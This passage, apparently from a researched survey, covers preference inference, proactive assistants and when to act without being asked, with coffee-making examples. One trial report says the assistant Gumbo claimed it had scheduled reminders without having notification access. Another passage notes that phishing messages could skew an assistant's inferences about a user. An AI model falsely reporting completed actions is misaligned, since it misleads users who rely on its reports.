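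Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. For example, if someone is almost indifferent between coffee and tea and chooses coffee on 50.5% of mornings, a slightly unrepresentative sample will make it look as though they prefer tea. The distance measure ignores how strong preferences are, so it counts this as a complete reversal, although the person would hardly mind getting tea instead.

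These are worst-case results, as Skalse and Abate point out. One pair of badly matched reward functions is enough to show that a guarantee fails, even if most inferences would be fine. An algorithm limited to small, simple rewards would never assign a reward of 899 to walking into a kitchen. Restricting the possible rewards is therefore a good defence, as long as the person's real reward function is still among them.

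### People who are still finding out what they like

Standard choice models also assume that people already know what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. A system that treated the early choices as settled preferences would misjudge what the person likes.

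A person who is still learning to choose well can be modelled as a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. A recommender can do nearly as well as this person by suggesting whatever they chose last time. If the best film of an evening is worth 1, the recommender's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's. If the person loses a total of 10 over their first 100 evenings, the recommender loses at most 11, or 0.11 per evening.

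However, no algorithm can be sure of learning how much such a person likes everything else. Once they have settled on thrillers, they may never watch another comedy, and their choices then don't show whether comedies are a close second or a distant last. This matters when there are no thrillers left to suggest. An algorithm can learn more if the person keeps choosing noisily while their estimates of their own tastes improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that counting this person's choices eventually recovers all the values, given β and a fixed total for the values.

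### Records that lack what the person saw

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the records don't include blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose the wrong treatment 25% of the time, even though every patient received the right one.

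A home assistant can make the same mistake. Suppose someone wakes with a sore throat one morning in four, and drinks tea on those mornings and coffee on the rest. To an assistant that can't detect sore throats, this looks like a mild preference for coffee, with a value gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. But the person has a strong preference every morning, and the assistant will often make the wrong drink when they are ill.

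As with the driver who sometimes took the slow route to work, an observer can't tell from the records whether the doctors are inconsistent or know something the observer doesn't. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are experts and ask how much information would have to be missing for their decisions to look right. Their method fits one reward function to the recorded data, then keeps it fixed and finds the smallest adjustments for each patient that would explain the remaining decisions. In their experiments, the adjustments grew with the amount of missing information. An analyst can use this as a warning not to trust a dataset, but it doesn't recover the missing facts. Because the method assumes the doctors are experts, it would also treat their real mistakes as signs of missing information.

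### When one person wants two things

The person who eats sweets may want them now and also want to be someone who doesn't eat them, rather than have a single goal that they pursue badly. In 2022, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modelled media users with two conflicting sets of preferences, one impulsive and one forward-looking. They asked what happens when a platform's operators sincerely want to serve its users but can only see how much people use it.

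In a simplified example, someone deliberately opens a video feed to watch one video, which is worth 4 to their reflective side. After each video, there is a 90% chance that they watch another on impulse. Each extra video reduces the session's value to that side by 0.3. On average they watch nine extra videos, so the session is worth 4 − 2.7 = 1.3. If a pause between videos lowered the chance of continuing to 50%, they would watch one extra video on average and the session would be worth 3.7.

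A platform that measured viewing would remove the pause, because the person watches an average of ten videos without it and two with it. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, continuing 90% of the time implies that another video is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than stopping, even though the person's reflective side would rather stop. The person's return the next day doesn't correct this estimate, because even the long session was worth more than nothing.

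The best reply is to look for choices that the reflective side makes. The owner of the imaginary smart pantry ate Doritos quickly but only ever bought small bags, and the purchases were the better evidence of what they wanted. A system could use orders placed a week ahead, or a website the user has blocked, in the same way. This requires some theory of which side is in charge at which moment, and a judgement that the reflective side should take priority, which isn't always right. Someone who plans every evening around work may be better off giving in to an impulse to see friends.

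Economists who design policies for imperfectly rational people have a similar problem. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) concludes that planners rarely know enough about people's preferences and behaviour to choose the best policy. It recommends that researchers work with the partial knowledge they can defend instead of filling the gaps with convenient assumptions.

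### Predicting choices in a new setting

Knowing someone's goal may not be enough to predict what they will do in a new setting, because that also depends on what they believe. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an agent's past behaviour can reveal about what it will do in a new setting. They wrote about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that picks what it believes is best. They assume that an observer knows the agent's goal and can see how its decisions turn out, and that the agent correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the familiar setting.

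In one paper's example (names added here for clarity), a medical agent chooses between an old and a new treatment. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is naturally good, the new treatment always works and the old one works half the time. The agent will now treat patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. It has never seen this drug's effect on the other 60%, and may believe anything about them. Its estimate of the new treatment's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and its estimate of the old one's anywhere from 20% to 80%. The new treatment's estimated advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points, so an observer can't predict which treatment the agent will choose.

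If 80% of patients had naturally good blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well for them, the ranges would be 80–100% and 40–60%, and the agent would have to choose the new treatment. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision in this way. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old setting. A person's past choices are therefore a fairly safe guide for an assistant predicting what they will do on a slightly unusual morning, but may be of very little help in predicting their first week in a new country.

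### Helping without inferring a reward

All these problems arise because the assistant is trying to work out what the person wants. It could instead try to increase what the person is able to do, and leave the choice of goal to them. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train assistants to do this by maximising the person's empowerment, which measures how much their current action affects the future:

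I(*a*; *s*⁺ | *s*) = E[log (P(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*) / P(*s*⁺ | *s*))]

Here *s* is the present state, *a* is the person's action and *s*⁺ is a later state. The formula measures how much information the action carries about the future. Suppose a person opens two cupboards equally often, one for coffee and one for tea. If each cupboard always holds the right drink, the person's empowerment is 1 bit. If someone has mixed up the jars so that each cupboard holds the wrong drink 10% of the time, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If both cupboards contain only coffee, it is zero. An assistant can raise empowerment by putting the jars back in the right cupboards, without knowing which drink the person prefers.

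The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity over time, so it also prepares for later choices. Earlier work estimated empowerment from how much the final state varies when actions are random, which is hard in complex settings. Myers and colleagues instead train neural networks to estimate which futures follow from the person's actual actions. Their assistant outperformed earlier methods in a grid world where obstacles block the person's way, and it also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

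In 2025, Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to a coding assistant that fills in predictable code and leaves the important decisions to the programmer. The 18 participants in a study preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, maximising empowerment over a long enough horizon guarantees people a minimum average reward. The method doesn't need a model of the person's rewards, but the proof does. It assumes that people follow the Boltzmann model, that they can reach every state, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are much more concentrated, and an assistant gains nothing by making it easier to reach states that few people want, such as being locked in a cupboard.

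The measure can also reward the wrong kind of help. The measure depends on how varied a person's choices are, so someone who has coffee on 19 mornings out of 20 scores at most 0.29 bits on a choice between coffee and tea. An assistant could raise this to 1 bit by making them less sure of what they want. The person who wants to stop eating sweets would benefit from losing that option, but an empowering assistant has a reason to keep the sweets within reach.

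The 2025 paper *When Empowerment Disempowers* describes simulations of shared spaces in which an assistant that empowered one person significantly reduced another's influence and rewards. When the assistant empowered both people jointly, it did less harm to the other person, but its user got less reward.

Even with one person, an empowering assistant would tend to prepare for a job rather than finish it. It would boil the water and set out both coffee and tea, which helps whichever the person wants. It would have little reason to pour the coffee, even for someone who has wanted coffee every morning for a year and is late for work, because pouring it would remove the choice.

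## Predicting needs across a person's daily activity

The assistant in the kitchen had a designer's list of possible goals, and the person had started to act on one of them by walking to the grinder. Neither is true when someone will run out of coffee beans on Thursday, or has just received a wedding invitation and doesn't own a suit. Nobody can list every goal a person might have in a year, and this person hasn't yet done anything to reveal the need.

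The assistant must then work out the person's goals from a record of past activity and predict when each need will arise. Bayesian goal inference can still help once the person starts to act, but by then it may be too late to have anything ready.

### Statements about the user

Shaikh and colleagues' General User Model (2025) describes users in sentences instead of using a list of goals. A vision model first transcribes the user's screen and actions. A language model then writes an explanation of what these might show, a statement about the user, and a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to a maximum of 1. Given a wedding invitation, it might write that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with a confidence of 1, and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4. The second score is lower because the screen showed nothing about a suit.

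The system next searches its older statements for related ones. It scores each older statement by the words it shares with the new one, then multiplies the score by exp(−2α*t*), where *t* is the older statement's age in days and α is how quickly it goes out of date. The language model chooses α for each statement. With α = 0.1, a statement keeps 82% of its score after a day, and with α = 1 it keeps 14%. "Is a PhD student" should therefore have a low α and "is eating ice cream" a high one.

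Finally, the language model rewrites related statements to fit the new evidence and gives them a new confidence. In one example, the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and later sent one to a colleague during a meeting. The system gave each of these statements a confidence of 0.6, then merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 1. For comparison, under Bayes' rule, two independent signs that would each raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 would together raise it to only 0.69. The language model estimates its confidence without doing this calculation, so only testing can show whether the estimates are reliable.

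In the email study described earlier, participants rated 76% of the statements drawn from their last 200 emails as accurate. The researchers also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a statement's confidence and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). For a statement with a confidence of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if true and 0.64 if false, so lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17. A version that couldn't search its older statements was about as accurate but scored 0.36.

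However, a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18, almost as good as the full system. In the later trial with screenshots, 79% of the statements were accurate and the Brier score was 0.28. A constant confidence of 0.79 would have scored better, at 0.17. Most of the error came from confidences that were too low. The confidences may still be useful for ranking statements, but an assistant that treated them as probabilities would often hold back when it was right.

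An accurate statement may also be useless. For example, participants marked as correct a statement that the user knew investments can lose money. The five-day trial was a better test of usefulness, because an assistant called Gumbo turned the statements into suggestions and tried to carry them out. It watched silently for a day and made suggestions over the next four. The five participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant received a moving plan that took account of her roommate, budget and move-in date, although half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English.

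A further 21% of the suggestions were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. For example, it told one participant that it had scheduled reminders for him, although it had no access to notifications. Today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Other suggestions came too late, when the participant had finished or nearly finished the task. All five participants knew the researchers directly or through acquaintances, which may have made their ratings more generous.

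### Predicting the next action

A model can also predict what a user will do next without first describing them. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained a model called LongNAP to do this. In their example, a researcher has just read critical reviews of a paper. LongNAP first writes a brief guess about what might follow and uses it to search a memory of earlier observations and reasoning. The search might find notes that this person puts off writing, prefers the messaging app Slack, and divides work among co-authors. LongNAP then revises its guess and predicts a sequence of actions, such as checking the experiments and messaging the co-authors.

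Training LongNAP requires no human labels, because each prediction can be compared with what the person did next. LongNAP makes four attempts at each prediction, and another language model scores each attempt from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the person's real actions. Reinforcement learning then makes kinds of reasoning that scored well more likely, and the best reasoning is stored in memory.

The data consisted of 1.9 million screenshots taken from 20 people's phones over four weeks in March and April 2021. A vision model converted them into descriptions of about 360,000 actions. The researchers trained a separate LongNAP model for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. Each model had to predict the next eight actions from the previous 16. An action lasted about 15 seconds on average, so eight actions covered roughly two minutes.

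LongNAP's average similarity score was 0.38. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a much larger model, scored 0.27 when given relevant examples from the person's past. The researchers counted a prediction as a hit if it scored at least 0.5, which usually meant it had the main actions right but some details wrong. LongNAP's hit rate was 17% overall and 26% for the tenth of cases where it was most confident. In 36% of cases, at least one of 20 attempts was a hit.

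The same language model scored LongNAP in training and in the test, so LongNAP might have learned to make predictions that this particular model scores highly, whether or not they are accurate. But two of the researchers also compared predictions themselves, and they preferred LongNAP's to other methods' in 79% of comparisons. Some people were much easier to predict than others. For someone who used their phone almost entirely for online surveys, LongNAP scored 0.46 and Gemini 0.42. For someone who looked at houses during the day and used social media at night, LongNAP scored 0.39 and Gemini 0.24. LongNAP's advantage over Gemini shrank from 39% to 13% for people whose data wasn't used in training.

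A hit rate of 17% is impressive given how many things a person can do with a phone, but it is far too low for an assistant that acts on every prediction. Even the most confident predictions were wrong about three times in four. The model was small and its training hadn't finished, so newer versions should do better. The predictions also cover only two minutes, which is a bigger limitation for an assistant. Opening an app for someone who was about to open it saves little effort, and needs like Thursday's coffee beans are much further ahead.

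### Correct predictions of unwanted habits

Shaikh and colleagues introduce the prediction task with a person who snoozes their alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A good predictor will predict another snooze. If the person does snooze again, the prediction earns a high reward in training, whether or not they are glad about it later. The researchers also released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that can operate a computer. An assistant like this could correctly predict the next snooze and then snooze the alarm for the person.

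The prediction would still be useful if the assistant used it differently. Suppose the person usually gets up at 7:20 after setting the alarm for 7:00. An assistant that knows this can start the coffee at 7:15 so it's hot when they reach the kitchen. It doesn't need to know whether they approve of their snoozing, because they will want hot coffee either way. But to help with the snoozing itself, it has to decide whether to make it easier or harder. Setting the alarm for 7:00 the night before is some evidence that the person wants to get up then, but they may have chosen that time because they enjoy twenty minutes of dozing.

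The researchers recognise this problem, noting that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them do it. They suggest asking users about their values and using the answers to steer the predictions, but they haven't tested this. As with the smart pantry, more accurate prediction wouldn't solve the problem.

### A household robot that makes its own list of goals

Patel and Chernova designed GAP, a household robot system that predicts goals instead of single actions. It learns by watching a household, and its task is to put objects where people will need them.

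A language model reads each day's activity record and lists goals, such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". It can add, change or merge goals as more days go by. It then labels the recorded actions with the goals they served, except for a few unclear ones. For each goal, GAP builds a graph of the person's usual steps, with their usual timing and the probability that one step follows another. The graph for breakfast might show that the bowl nearly always comes out before the milk.

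During the day, GAP maintains many competing hypotheses about which goals the person is currently pursuing, and updates them after every action. A separate neural network uses the sequence of past goals to predict the next goal and when it will start, so the robot can prepare for breakfast before anyone enters the kitchen. GAP moves an object only if confidence in the prediction is high enough, nothing else has to be done with the object first, and the person will need it soon. It also factors in how often the person has accepted that move before, and doesn't immediately repeat a move the person has undone.

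Patel and Chernova compared GAP with SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, the two systems described at the start, in three simulated households with the same reacting user. They also tested a language model that simply predicted the user's next moves from recent activity, and a robot that was given all of the user's future moves in advance.

| Robot | Actions saved | Actions disturbed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 0.22 |
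| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 0.002 |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 0.08 |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 0.39 |
| Perfect knowledge | 44.4% | 8.2% | 0.62 |

Both percentages are shares of the actions the user would have taken without the robot. "Actions saved" counts the actions the user could skip, minus any extra ones needed to undo the robot's moves. "Actions disturbed" counts actions where the user had to fetch something from an unexpected place. Even with perfect knowledge, the robot saved less than half of the actions, because it moved only one step ahead and people often do several things in quick succession.

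Whether GAP is worth having depends on how much extra effort the disturbances cause. If a disturbance, such as having to look for a misplaced bowl, takes as much effort as one ordinary action, GAP's net benefit is 17.7 − 11.7 = 6% of the user's work. If it takes as much as 1.5 actions, the benefit is roughly zero. With the simpler scripted user, GAP saved 30.8% and disturbed 10.1%, so the benefit would reach zero only if each disturbance took as much effort as about three actions.

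Preparing for future goals was less reliable than helping with current ones. About a quarter of GAP's moves with the reacting user prepared for future goals, and 53% of these were right, compared with 62% of the moves for current goals. The simulated users pursued only goals already in the recorded data, whereas real people might take up others.

### How acting spoils the data

The prediction methods all learn from a record of what people do, which shows their behaviour without help as long as the assistant only watches. Once the assistant starts to act, it changes both the situations it will face and the behaviour it will learn from next.

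Patel and Chernova use a simple model to show how a robot's mistakes can lead to more mistakes by making the home less like the robot's training data. If the chance of a mistake at each step starts at 20% and rises by 2 percentage points with each mistake, it reaches 100% after 40 mistakes, which take about 80 steps on average. Mistakes can't build up this way in a test against recorded behaviour, because the person alone created each recorded situation. The model is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody corrects the robot's mistakes, but it would help explain why STREAK created more work than it saved.

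Good help also changes a person's behaviour. Patel and Chernova imagine a busy person who always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns for breakfast. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead of scrambled eggs. The robot has no record of omelettes because the person never had time to make one before it arrived. A robot that keeps preparing for scrambled eggs will be less useful than one that expects the change.

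The assistant's actions can appear to confirm its predictions. Suppose someone would choose cereal on 60% of mornings if left alone, but eats it on 90% of mornings when the bowl is already out. A robot that puts the bowl out every day and then retrains on those mornings will estimate that the person wants cereal 90% of the time, because its data no longer shows what they would choose without the bowl.

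Patel and Chernova tried removing the robot's mistakes from the training data, leaving only the user's own actions and the robot's accepted moves. With the scripted user, this reduced the actions saved by 14.3 percentage points and increased the actions disturbed by 19.1 points. They suggest that the cleaned data looked even less like the homes the robot had to work in, because those homes contained its mistakes.

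An assistant that learns from people's reactions gets none when it stays silent. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk this poses for Coco, a desktop assistant that learns from whether users engage with its suggestions. If users dismiss several suggestions, Coco makes fewer, receives less feedback, and could stop offering help. To prevent this, it also searches its records for moments when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. It treats these as missed chances to help, although the user may not have wanted any.

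Ten people used Coco for a week, and its average F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. Six of them received no suggestions they found helpful on the first day, but all six later received some. However, the researchers could count a missed need only when the user asked Coco for help. If Coco makes five useful suggestions and five unwanted ones, and the user asks for help five times, its F1 score is 0.5. If the user also wanted help ten more times but didn't ask, the true score would be 0.33. Users may also have learned over the week what was worth asking for, and the study had no comparison group to show how much this affected the scores.

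### Needs that past behaviour doesn't show

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems like these can anticipate only needs they can infer from past evidence and express in their existing terms. Better prediction improves the timing of help with familiar goals, but it doesn't reveal that the system's understanding lacks something important. They are especially concerned with "unknown unknowns", gaps that neither the person nor the system has detected.

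Suppose someone is drinking more and more coffee because an undiagnosed illness is making them tired. An assistant that predicts their needs will correctly predict that they need more beans and order them, but this may hide the problem. Without the assistant, the person might have noticed that a bag that used to last a month now lasts two weeks. Kaur and colleagues warn more generally that acting early can remove the evidence that would have shown a system's understanding to be wrong.

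The objection applies most clearly to GAP, which can add a goal to its list only after observing someone pursue it. It is weaker against systems built on language models, which can draw on general knowledge as well as the user's past. Gumbo could suggest renting a suit to someone who had never rented one, because people invited to weddings often need suits. A language model might also know that tiredness and increasing coffee consumption can be signs of illness. But it would have to raise this possibility unprompted, and a system trained to predict the next action isn't trained to do that. It also can't use evidence it isn't given. One of Gumbo's users regretted that it had missed what he did on his phone.

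Kaur and colleagues propose that the less an assistant understands, the easier its actions should be to reverse, and that it should ask about things nobody has considered. They say that managing interruptions and limiting what an agent may do are important, but don't establish whether the agent understands enough to step in at all. They are responding to the view that these controls are the main challenge. Their paper contains no experiments. It also leaves open how a system could detect that its understanding is incomplete, so for now the proposal is more useful as a warning about acting on too little understanding than as a design for an assistant.

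Users can fill some of the gaps if they can see and change what the system has inferred. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, give the example of someone who is comparing the cost of living in another city and looking at its schools. They may want a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a community where they no longer feel they belong. More screenshots won't always show which is true. Zhao and colleagues point out that juggling administrative tasks can be a sign that someone has taken on too much or is avoiding more important work.

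Sapkota and colleagues' system, Tempo, starts with the user's answers to twelve questions about their life. It groups what happens on the screen into actions, then activities, then long-term goals. The user can edit the result, and Tempo treats the edits as constraints when it updates the goals. Fourteen people used it for a week. They rated the accuracy of 80% of the goals at 1 or higher on a scale from −3 to 3. This shows that people recognised themselves in the goals, but some may have accepted a flattering description too easily. A week is also too short to tell whether the goals are really long-term.

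### The privacy cost of constant observation

These systems need a lot of data about a person. The LongNAP data contained about 95,000 screenshots per person for one month, and included banking and private messages. More observation generally improves the help, which gives people a reason to allow it. In the Gumbo trial, one participant said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Yet some participants soon forgot that Gumbo was running, and the two who wanted to keep it thought of ways to give it more data. Shaikh and colleagues warn that a cycle could form in which better suggestions lead people to share more.

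Filtering what the system stores can reduce the privacy risk. Before the General User Model stores anything, it retrieves what it has already inferred about the user's attitude to sharing. It then assesses what kind of information this is, whom it concerns and who would receive it. If a professor who discusses money only with his spouse types in a banking password, the filter should block it. This approach comes from the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting where the information arose.

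In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. One person was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Another flagged statements based on a phishing email, which the system had treated as evidence of the user's interests. An attacker could exploit this by sending messages designed to change what an assistant infers about someone. In the Gumbo trial, the filter allowed sensitive topics to be stored because a participant had discussed them with other people. A filter of this kind also has to read everything, including what it discards.

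Filtering for the user's preferences doesn't protect other people, whose messages and voices are also captured. Basu and Ranganathan (2026), in *Listening Alone, Understanding Together*, propose that always-listening assistants identify their owner's voice and record nobody else's. This leaves the assistant with only the owner's side of each conversation. To fill the gaps, different people's assistants would share missing details with each other, subject to consent.

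Another way to protect privacy is to process the data on the user's own device. The General User Model was designed to allow this, but its models ran on the researchers' servers during the tests. Coco shows that local processing is now practical, since its observing model ran on a single consumer graphics card. Its researchers received only counts of helpful suggestions, unhelpful suggestions and requests. To save computing power, Coco skipped screenshots that had barely changed and did its learning while the user was away.

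Information can still leave the device when the assistant acts. Gumbo could use an outside model to search the web if the user allowed it, and a search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago reveals something about the user's plans. The data stored on the device is also a risk. *Activity Frames* (2026) describes a system that records and organises screen activity entirely on the user's machine, and notes that its database is still sensitive and needs encryption.

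Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, argue that processing information locally doesn't determine which uses of it are justified. A local assistant can still combine a calendar entry with a private email, infer something that neither states, and put it in a message to a colleague. The inference may remain even after the user deletes the email. Chung and Badhe examined the public documentation for four systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft, including Microsoft's Recall, which stores searchable snapshots of a user's screen. The documents described only broad limits on what data each system could use, and didn't make clear whether users would be properly told when it used other tools or sent data elsewhere. Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, didn't test the systems, so some protections may exist without being documented.

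Keeping data on the device also does little to protect it from people who have access to the device. An employer may be able to inspect a work laptop, and a court may order a journalist to hand one over. A searchable history of everything done on a computer could be dangerous for someone who shares that computer with an abusive partner, even if none of the history reaches a server.

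## Deciding when to help without being asked

In the kitchen example, one move to the grinder raised the probability of coffee to 0.88. The assistant still has to decide whether to start the coffee, wait or ask. The right choice depends on both this probability and how bad a mistake would be.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a rule for deciding when to help without being asked, and illustrated it with LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with an appointment already filled in for them to correct.

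### When acting beats waiting

The person either needs the help or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a value and has the assistant choose the option with the higher expected value. Let doing nothing for someone who needs nothing have a value of 0. Write *B* for the benefit of wanted help, *F* for the cost of an unwanted act, and *M* for the cost of a missed chance to help. If *p* is the probability that the person needs the help, then

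value of acting = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*F*

value of waiting = −*pM*

Acting is better when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*F* > −*pM*. Moving every term that contains *p* to one side gives *p*(*B* + *F* + *M*) > *F*, so the assistant should act when

*p* > *F* / (*B* + *F* + *M*)

Suppose making coffee has a value of 4 if the person wants it and −6 if they don't, because someone has to throw it away and clean up. Failing to make coffee the person wants has a value of −2. The assistant should then act if the probability that the person wants coffee is above 6/12 = 0.5. At a probability of 0.88, the expected value of acting is 0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 6 = 2.8 and that of waiting is −1.76, so the assistant should start the coffee.

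Now suppose these are the last beans in the house, and if the person doesn't want coffee now, they are saving the beans for guests this evening. If using them up by mistake has a value of −54, the threshold rises to 54/60 = 0.9. Acting then has a value of −2.96, which is worse than waiting, although the person is as likely to want coffee as before.

The threshold also changes from moment to moment. Horvitz points out that an unwanted offer is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, and that being in a hurry makes a missed chance worse. If *M* rises from 2 to 8 because the person is late for work, the threshold for the coffee falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

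This reasoning is sound if the probabilities and values are right, but nobody can measure the values directly. LookOut came with default values, which users could change, and it also let them set the thresholds themselves. A threshold implies a judgement about these values, so someone who chooses 0.9 is treating an unwanted act as nine times as bad as *B* and *M* put together. Accurate probabilities matter just as much. Gumbo, the assistant built on the General User Model, uses Horvitz's rule, so it will fail to help when it should if its confidences are too low.

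### Asking first, or doing less

An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted act, but when someone wants help, asking first is worth a little less than helping without asking. Suppose asking "Coffee?" is worth 3 if the person wants coffee, since they get it after answering, and −1 if they don't. Waiting is worth −2 if they want coffee and 0 if they don't. If *p* is the probability that they want coffee, asking is better than waiting when 3*p* − (1 − *p*) > −2*p*, which means when *p* is above about 0.17. Comparing asking with acting gives a second threshold, above which acting is better.

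| Cost of unwanted coffee | Wait | Ask | Start the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| 54 | Below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |

When the probability that the person wants coffee is 0.88, the assistant should still start the coffee in the ordinary case, but ask first if these are the last beans. Being able to ask matters more when the evidence is weaker. If the person often walks to the grinder out of routine, the probability that they want coffee after that move is only 0.63. An assistant that could only act or wait would still start the coffee, but one that can speak should ask. This calculation covers a single decision, and an assistant that plans several steps ahead can also consider how the answer will help it later.

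An assistant can also limit the harm from its mistakes by doing less. When LookOut couldn't find an exact time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends this as a general principle, since doing less but getting it right can save the user from having to undo a wrong guess. In the kitchen, the assistant could boil the water, which a tea drinker also needs.

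### Choosing the moment

Help that someone wants can still arrive at the wrong time. Horvitz measured how long several LookOut users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. This time varied little among short messages, rose quickly with length for medium ones, and levelled off for long ones. LookOut used this curve to delay its offers of help until the user had probably finished reading, and could fit a new curve to an individual user.

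LookOut also kept an offer on the screen longer when the user was more likely to want the help, and longer still if its microphone picked up a "hmm". If the user didn't reply, it apologised and disappeared. Horvitz wanted it to resemble a courteous butler. The paper doesn't report whether people got more done with it.

An assistant used away from a desk has to detect when its user needs help. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant for smart glasses that might show the next bus time as its wearer approaches a stop. When they adapted existing language models to this kind of task, the models offered unnecessary help and also missed moments when the person needed it. Taking video frames less often saved power but missed important events when the wearer was moving around. ProAgent therefore runs low-power sensors all the time and uses their readings to decide when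 the camera should take frames more often.

In a user study with 20 participants, 85% were satisfied with ProAgent and willing to use it in daily life. This is encouraging, but willingness to use an assistant doesn't measure how much its interruptions disrupt people over months of real use.

### Why worthwhile offers can add up to too many

The threshold is set for each offer as if it were the only one that day. Suppose an assistant has twenty possible offers, each with a 60% chance of being useful, and the values are again 4, 6 and 2. Each offer has an expected gain over silence of 0.6 × (4 + 2) − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2, so the assistant should make all twenty under this rule.

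But people get tired of interruptions. Suppose the first offer causes no extra annoyance and each later offer causes 0.2 more than the one before. The seventh then causes 1.2, which cancels its benefit, and every later offer does more harm than good. The first six offers have a net benefit of 4.2. All twenty have a benefit of 24 but cause 38 in extra annoyance, so they leave the person 14 worse off than if the assistant had said nothing.

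An unwanted offer can also make other offers less useful, which is hard to see when deciding on each one separately. Someone who has dismissed ten suggestions may not read the eleventh, even if it is the most useful of the day. An assistant can allow for this by making only the best few of its possible offers, or by saving some for when the person is already talking to it. Neither helps much if several apps on the same phone each use their own threshold for making offers, without accounting for the other apps.

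### Learning from accepted and dismissed offers

People differ in how much help they want, so a single threshold won't suit everyone. An assistant can learn from which offers a person accepts, but a dismissal is ambiguous. The assistant may have overestimated *p* because the person didn't need the help, or underestimated *F* because they wanted it at a quieter moment.

In 2006, Hui and Boutilier presented a help system for text editing, intended partly for people with mild cognitive or physical impairments. It used the user's behaviour to estimate both their type, which stays the same, and their present state, which changes. It then chose the kind of help, or no help, with the highest expected utility. Such a system can treat a dismissed offer of help as evidence that the moment was bad, without concluding that the user dislikes being helped.

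Coco, the desktop assistant from Shao and colleagues, uses a language model rather than a calculated threshold to decide when to offer help. The model looks at recent screenshots and writes down what is happening, what the user probably intends, and whether to offer help, with a reason. If the user engages with an offer, Coco keeps that decision as a good example. If the user rejects the offer, the model writes a corrected version of the decision. Coco then learns from these examples, either by adjusting a small set of added weights in the model or by revising a list of rules in its instructions.

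One of the researchers used Coco for a week and examined the rules it had learned. By the second day, it treated a "TODO" on the screen as a chance to help. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the whole document. By the seventh, it had learned to help with writing new text but not with adding material the researcher had already checked. A single numerical threshold couldn't express these distinctions, but the evidence comes from only one user, who had helped build the system.

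### Why dismissals teach silence

An assistant that learns only from dismissals can estimate *F* but not *B* or *M*. It behaves as though both were zero, which makes the threshold 6/6 = 1, so it acts only when it is certain. Counting accepted offers as well adds *B* and lowers the threshold to 6/10 = 0.6. The assistant also needs evidence of missed chances to reach the correct threshold of 0.5.

An assistant that wrongly stays silent also can't discover its mistake. Suppose it gives up on a kind of help if the person dismisses the first two offers. Someone who wants this help 60% of the time will still dismiss both offers 16% of the time by chance. The assistant then makes no more offers of this kind, so the person has no chance to accept one.

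Coco's search for missed chances, described earlier, is one way to solve this problem. For each missed chance, the model marks its earlier decision to stay silent as wrong and rewrites it. This makes Coco more likely to offer help in similar situations, and when it does, the person's reaction shows whether the guess was right.

The researchers also tested Coco on simulated users with four attitudes to help. With the model from the week-long trial, Coco's average F1 score rose from 0.19 to 0.48, compared with 0.39 when the researchers simply gave it a description of the user. But the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%, and about half of the offers were still unwanted.

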